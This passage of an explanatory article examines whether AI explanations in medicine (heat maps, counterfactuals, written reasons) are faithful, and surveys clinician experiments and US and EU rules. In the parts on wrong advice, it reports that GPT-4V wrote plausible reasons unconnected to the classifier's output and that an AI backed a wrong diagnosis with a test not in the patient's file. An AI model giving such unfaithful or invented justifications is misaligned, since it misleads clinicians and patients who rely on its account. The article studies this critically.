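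Readers tend to fill this gap with what they already know. A radiologist who sees a highlighted lung thinks of cloudiness, because that is what they would look for there. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) links the appeal of heat maps in medicine to how well they fit doctors' background knowledge. Grote also notes that image networks tend to rely more on texture than on shape. If a heat map highlights a tumor, a doctor may assume that the network recognized the tumor's outline when it responded to the lighting.

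Published studies make the same unsupported inference. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* shows heat maps of three CT images and concludes that the model "is paying attention to relevant locations of the image". Even if that is true, it doesn't show what the model detected there. A January 2026 review, *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images*, still described Grad-CAM as a way to verify whether a network focuses on clinically meaningful skin features.

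*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs before classifying the X-ray. Its heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the data set.

### Dermatologists name what changed

In the 2023 paper *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that judge from a photograph whether a spot on the skin is malignant. Their audit is the best example of engineers and doctors working out together which properties a classifier uses. The photographs showed melanomas, the deadliest skin cancers, and harmless spots that resemble them. Some were taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the skin, and others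 with ordinary cameras.

The machine-learning experts trained generative models to turn each photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. An earlier form of this technique could also change details that did not affect the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues modified the training to encourage only changes that did.

Two dermatologists then independently compared the versions without knowing which one the classifier had called malignant or which classifier was involved. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences, first in their own words and later with the help of a list built from those descriptions. There were 192 pairs for each classifier. At half an hour per 20 pairs, the whole audit would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

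The researchers also checked whether dermatologists use each property to diagnose melanoma. These were some of the results:

| What changed | Which conclusion it favored | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker spot | Malignant, with one exception | Yes |
| More colors in the spot | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Brown marks on the surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Not in established guidelines, but they may reflect age or sun exposure |
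| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in magnified images, sometimes malignant in ordinary photographs | No |
| Pinker surroundings | Depended on the classifier | No, probably an effect of lighting or color balance |
| Darker surrounding skin, in ordinary photographs | Malignant | No |

A heat map would probably not have shown most of these properties, because the darkness of a spot and the number of colors in it involve the same pixels, and a pink tint covers the whole picture.

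The researchers verified one result separately by shifting the colors of 20,260 magnified images and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's output toward benign and another's toward malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. There was no reliable way to change most of the other properties in isolation, so the evidence for those comes only from the generated pairs.

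Even a named property can have several causes. When the property is darker surrounding skin, the classifier could be responding to skin tone, shadows or the camera's exposure, which the generative model may have mixed together. This property was most prominent for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The effect of hair is also unexplained. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who worked on the audit, suggests that a classifier's training images may have included many melanomas on hairy skin. Someone would have to check the images to confirm this. For the same explanation to apply to the magnified images, where hair usually shifted the output toward "benign", hair would have to be more common in the training images of benign lesions.

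The dermatologists in the audit may also miss a subtle change that has a large effect on a classifier, and they can only report differences they can describe. How often they noticed a property is therefore a rough guide to its importance to the classifier.

A recognized sign can still lead to a wrong conclusion. One of the apps, Scanoma, classified a harmless spot as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy for the same reason, so an expert can tell the patient that the false alarm was medically reasonable. Scanoma gave another false alarm partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, which is not a reason a dermatologist would give.

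### Signals that doctors cannot name

Some networks extract information that specialists cannot see in the images. The best-known example is identifying a person's sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that did this with an AUROC of 0.97. The result surprised ophthalmologists because they cannot readily tell male and female retinas apart.

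Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUROC of 0.93 with a network trained on 173,819 photographs. On 252 patients at a London eye hospital, the network's accuracy was 78.6 percent overall, 85.4 percent when the center of the retina was healthy and 69.4 percent when it was diseased. This difference suggests that the network uses features of the eye and not just a quirk of the camera, although disease might also lower accuracy by making the image unfamiliar. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUROC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans in a hospital population with a wider mix of patients.

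Korot and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the optic nerve and the large blood vessels, but again this gives only a location. Yamashita and colleagues instead measured features that people can define, such as the angles of blood vessels, in 111 photographs and used them to predict sex with an AUROC of 0.78. These features therefore contain some information about sex, but DeGrave points out that the networks may not be using the same ones. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

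Not knowing which feature the network uses to predict a person's sex does little harm, because researchers can check every prediction against the recorded sex and nobody needs the network to find it out. When a network predicts disease, an unexplained signal could be a discovery or a shortcut, and a patient's treatment may depend on which it is.

### A possible new sign of Alzheimer's disease

An unnamed signal becomes more useful when researchers can turn it into something measurable. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (Goodfire, January 2026) reports an attempt to do this. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, worked with Prima Mente, the developer of Pleiades, a model that processes short fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. A classifier built on Pleiades' activations can detect Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers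 wanted to know how.

Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on that. Using probes, they found that both methylation and the length of the DNA fragments could be read from the model's last layer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate which of its features mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Switching those features off and checking whether the diagnoses changed would test more directly whether the classifier relies on them.

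The researchers next asked whether fragment length could predict the disease without Pleiades. They calculated 2,478 measures of length and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in their data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. They combined these in a logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from a separate study:

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% margin of error |
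|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but with only 25 people, the margins of error overlap so much that the ranking could be due to chance. The full combination did no better than guessing on a group with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it does not simply detect any disease of the nervous system.

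The result is a testable hypothesis with little clinical confirmation so far and no laboratory confirmation. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or merely correlate with some other difference between the groups. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, that alone might change how the DNA breaks up. The test on a separate study makes such an explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because that study could have had a similar imbalance. Tests on larger groups were under way in January 2026. Even if they succeed, laboratory experiments would be needed to show why Alzheimer's disease changes the length of DNA fragments in the blood.

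## Whether an approximate explanation is worth giving

The explanations doctors usually see are heat maps, scores or a few written reasons. These leave out most of what the model computed, and parts of them may be false. Researchers disagree about whether a doctor is better off with such an explanation or with none, and several experiments have tested this on clinicians.

### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

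Cynthia Rudin published the best-known argument against post-hoc explanations in 2019. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote its central claim before replying to it. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. If a simple explanation gave the same output as the complex model for every possible patient, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model.
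2. If the hospital still needs the model, the explanation must give a different output for some patients.
3. The explanation misdescribes the model for those patients, and the doctor doesn't know which patients they are.
4. Hospitals should therefore use models that people can read directly.

Step 3 is a practical problem even when an explanation is right most of the time. Suppose a hospital explains a complex triage model with a short list of rules and compares the two on 1,000 patients:

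| Patients | Number | Rules give the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 900 | 890 |
| With asthma | 100 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 930 |

The rules match the model for 93 percent of patients, but for patients with asthma they disagree with it more often than they agree. The hospital would discover this only if it checked those patients separately. Even when the rules match the model's answer, they could give the wrong reason for it, for example by using hematocrit where the model uses hemoglobin.

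Rudin's argument works well against explanations that stand in for the model, such as rules, decision trees or the weighted sums that LIME fits, but it doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. The statement "Without the stiff neck, the model would have put her risk at 15 percent" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is exactly true, and an expert can confirm it by running the model once. An incomplete statement misleads only if the doctor draws a conclusion it doesn't support. That is a serious risk with input scores, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even correct scores can fail to show how a model would respond to a change.

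### What readable models cost in accuracy

Step 4 assumes that a readable model can do the job. Many researchers believe that readable models are less accurate, and in 2016 the US defense research agency DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and readability. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that Rudin considers this trade-off a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful inputs. Rudin adds that researchers who can read a model's results can process the data better next time, which may make the readable model the more accurate one. In this view, hospitals should use a black box only after someone has shown that no readable model is as accurate.

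The pneumonia records support Rudin, because the additive model of Caruana and colleagues closed most of the accuracy gap with the neural networks, and reading it exposed problems in the data. Accurate, readable models are harder to build for images and free text. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, are as critical of post-hoc explanations as Rudin is, but they warn that banning black boxes would mean giving up deep learning and whatever benefits it brings. They expect the loss of accuracy to matter most in image recognition and genetic analysis. The knee models with named concepts were as accurate as an ordinary network, but the part that turned pixels into concepts was still unreadable. No readable model performs nearly as well as a language model at reading a patient's notes.

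For some decisions, Babic and colleagues would still prefer a readable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Their example is a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine. Patients competing for a machine have a claim to know the rules in advance, and a hospital can't publish the rules of a network that nobody can read. But for a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, they think accuracy matters more than understanding.

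### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London objects to giving up accuracy for the sake of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Patients accept such drugs because they work. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit to patients makes up for the models' errors.

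In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanations, such as heat maps, cannot support decisions about individual patients. They want developers to test models rigorously, including on data from other hospitals, and they advise against requiring explanations before a model can be used clinically. They think explanations are more useful to engineers looking for faults in a model.

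The comparison with drugs is a better argument for requiring trials than for accepting black boxes. Regulators normally approve a drug after randomized trials in patients, but Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing equivalence to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial. A drug's chemistry also stays the same when a patient moves to another hospital, while the networks that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia did worse at a hospital that wasn't in their training data.

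Validation also has gaps. A network that relies on chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung could pass tests at many hospitals, and a high success rate doesn't help a doctor recognize when the model is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues would reply that current explanations don't help with that either, a claim that experiments can test.

### Why doctors may prefer the less accurate model

Hatherley and colleagues replied to London in 2023 that patients benefit from a model's output only through what doctors do with it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, especially when they find the algorithm opaque.

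A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80 percent of cases. A black box is right in 90 percent, but doctors follow it only half the time. A readable model is right in 87 percent, and doctors follow it nine times out of ten. If the cases in which they follow the advice are a random selection, the results are:

black box: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85 percent

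readable model: 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 80 = 86.3 percent

The result depends on the size of the difference in use, which a hospital would have to measure. It would also change if training persuaded doctors to use the black box more.

Some doctors also don't need the most accurate system. In an interview study described in the 2023 paper, a pathologist wanted the system only to point out suspicious areas, and said it didn't have to be very accurate because the pathologist would examine those areas anyway. For that purpose, knowing why the system marked an area may be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

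This argument supports readable models, but it doesn't automatically apply to post-hoc explanations. If a heat map persuades doctors to follow a black-box model, they will also follow it more often when it is wrong.

### False understanding and useful simplification

Babic and colleagues think that post-hoc explanations can mislead doctors. A second program produces the reasons, which may have no causal connection with the prediction. The doctor then wrongly believes they understand the model, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and that an investigator who relies on such explanations after a mistake may be misled about its cause.

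Hatherley and colleagues' 2025 defence of post-hoc explanations accepts that they only approximate a model but denies that this makes them useless. Scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that are literally false. An explanation could likewise give doctors a functional understanding, which is the ability to predict how the output will change when the patient's data change. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions.

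The prediction test measures functional understanding, so a hospital can check this claim for its own model. The comparison with science is less convincing. An engineer knows roughly when it is safe to ignore air resistance, as with a falling stone but not a feather. A doctor who reads a heat map usually doesn't know where the approximation fails.

Another defence of approximate explanations is that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. Experts often misdescribe how they reached a judgment, and their explanations can be biased and overconfident, yet medicine relies on them. The point about the standard is fair, but doctors can question a colleague and ask for the evidence, which they can't do with a heat map.

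Finally, Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation can help a doctor justify a decision even if it isn't the reason for the model's output. Suppose a network classifies a mole as malignant because of the color of the surrounding skin, but the explanation mentions an irregular border. If the border is irregular, the doctor has a good reason for a biopsy. But the doctor can't rely on the explanation for the next mole, because the network's output doesn't depend on the border. They concede this in a footnote, where they write that insincere justifications cannot reliably guide action.

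It proposes combining post-hoc explanations with what two other researchers call institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, how they tried to avoid bias, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Clinicians seem to want this kind of information. Mingels (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and found that the clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on an output. They largely left trust and accountability to institutions.

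Babic and colleagues suggest instead letting users change the inputs and see how the model responds, which has some of the same benefits. Their example is a decision aid that a doctor and expectant parents can use together when a baby may be born too early to survive. The answers come from the model itself, so they don't depend on an approximation that could be wrong.

### Testing explanations on clinicians

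The effect of an explanation on accuracy has two parts, which can have opposite signs:

overall change = share of correct advice × change when the advice is correct + share of wrong advice × change when it is wrong

An explanation that only makes people follow the model more often will improve their overall accuracy if the model is usually right. Only their accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong shows whether the explanation helps them notice errors.

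Jabbour and colleagues measured both parts in a randomized study that appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants, who were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with a normal model's predictions and some with those of a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73 percent:

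| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) also concludes that the heat maps did little to help. The margin of error runs from a further loss of about 3 points to a recovery of about 7, so moderate protection is still possible, but heat maps are not a dependable safeguard against a model this biased, at least for readers like these.

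### Gains when the model is right

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. A study of brain scans, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026, found that this was a larger problem than following bad advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), an earlier abstract, describes the experiment. In three separate sessions, 125 readers looked for bleeding in the same 50 head CT scans, once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Fifty of the readers were radiologists, and the advice was correct for 80 percent of the scans, according to Yesil's summary, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026).

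Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. A reader who is right 80 percent of the time without help would then be right 88 percent of the time. This increase combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added. According to the abstract, the annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. They did not make reading significantly faster.

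The annotations may help by showing radiologists where to look, which has little to do with explaining the model. A mark that directs a radiologist to a faint area of bleeding is useful even if the network used something else to reach its conclusion, because the radiologist can see the blood there. This would also fit the benefit on difficult scans, where a reader is most likely to overlook the bleeding.

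Other experiments had similar results, though some of the effects were small. The 2025 defence cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the predictions alone. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations, which compared the image with typical examples, reduced the error slightly more, but not significantly in statistical terms.

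### Protection when the model is wrong

Senoner's radiologists were also more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. Most of the other evidence on wrong advice is less encouraging, and the clearest figures come from people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Everyone received exactly ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. The participants were divided among four kinds of advice, with these changes in accuracy in percentage points:

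| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations look best in the last column only because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, written explanations would do more harm than good below about 58 percent accuracy. People also trusted explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

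One network classified the moles, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the result, so the explanations could be faithful to the network's computations only by luck. When the network wrongly labeled a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as asymmetric, a usual sign of melanoma, which sounded like a diagnosis to someone without medical training.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in photographs of various skin conditions. The doctors' first guess was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI and about 33 percent with it. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 percentage points) and smallest with written explanations (17.7), but the difference was not statistically significant. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026)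 gives the same ranking, based on the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But the doctors were right in only about one case in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would get the same score. Medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the doctors did, so expertise probably does offer some protection, though the experiment can't show how much.

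When doctors saw the AI's advice and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Average final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the benefit is still uncertain.

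Training doctors to evaluate AI doesn't remove the problem. Bihorac describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six cases. Physicians whose AI gave wrong suggestions in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given only accurate suggestions. In one case the AI supported its wrong diagnosis with a muscle test that was not in the patient's file, an error the physicians could have caught by looking for the test.

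The format of a written explanation can also matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats and found that step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic performance, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Steps may be easier to check than a list, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer.

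### Trust and satisfaction are poor measures

Many studies ask people how much they trust or like an explanation, which doesn't measure either part of its effect on accuracy. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals rated 16 imaginary AI systems. Whether a system gave an explanation affected trust about six times as much as its stated accuracy did. The ratio would depend on how far apart the stated accuracies were, but a developer could evidently gain more trust by adding an explanation than by improving the model.

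*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a November 2026 study that compared the preferences of physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, such as "With a normal blood count, the system would not have suggested this test." These findings can help an expert decide how to word a true explanation, but not whether an explanation is true, because a false account of a mechanism might also please both groups.

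The experiments therefore support part of each side's case. Explanations can help clinicians accept correct advice, as the 2025 defence claims, most plausibly when they point to something the clinician can verify. They have not reliably protected people from wrong advice, which is what Ghassemi and colleagues feared. A hospital that wants to give doctors heat maps or written reasons should separately measure the effect on its own cases where the model is wrong, because doctors can do better overall while doing worse on those cases.

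### What US law requires

US law does not require every medical model to explain itself. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 instead uses explanation to help decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Software for health professionals is exempt only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
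- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the method, the data behind it and the validation results. The software should also show which of the patient's data it used and whether any were missing.

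Heckerling's rule could easily pass the review condition, since a doctor can see the five findings, the weights and the published study. Software that analyzes images, such as an X-ray network, is a device however well its conclusions are explained. A list of Shapley values for a complex risk model would probably not pass on its own, because it identifies the inputs that mattered but not the medical evidence that connects them to the recommendation.

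The hardest case is a language model that recommends paracetamol over ibuprofen and cites the patient's warfarin use as the reason. The doctor can review the medical grounds, but not how the model arrived at its advice. If "basis" means the medical grounds, a plausible rationale with checkable facts could be enough, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its recommendation. No current language model would pass if the word refers to the model's computation. The AMA's 2025 standard leaves much the same question open.

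Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and ask for evidence that it is safe and effective, which is close to what London and Ghassemi would want.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one rule on information for the hospital and another on explanations for the patient. Both cover systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the original timetable, the rules for uses listed in Annex III apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should therefore check the dates in the amended text.

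Article 13 requires a developer to make the system transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. The article does not prescribe a method or require a record of the network's internal steps.

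For an X-ray network, the most useful information under Article 13 would be validation results for different groups of patients, the threshold, and an explanation of what the score means. If the product displays heat maps, the instructions should also name the method and baseline and warn that a bright area doesn't show what the network detected there. A developer who presented the heat map as the network's medical reason would make the output harder to interpret correctly.

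Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation from the organization that made a decision about them. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, but not diagnostic devices in general. A patient who wants to know why a network found cancer on a scan therefore usually has no claim under this article.

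Where the right applies, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't define those words further. A hospital could tell an emergency patient, "The system put you in the third priority group, mainly because your oxygen level was normal. If it had been below 92 percent, the system would have put you in the second. A nurse reviewed this and agreed." A patient could understand this, unlike a list of activations, and it describes the system's role, which a heat map would not. An engineer can check the statement about oxygen by running the system again with the lower value, and the hospital's records should show what the nurse did.
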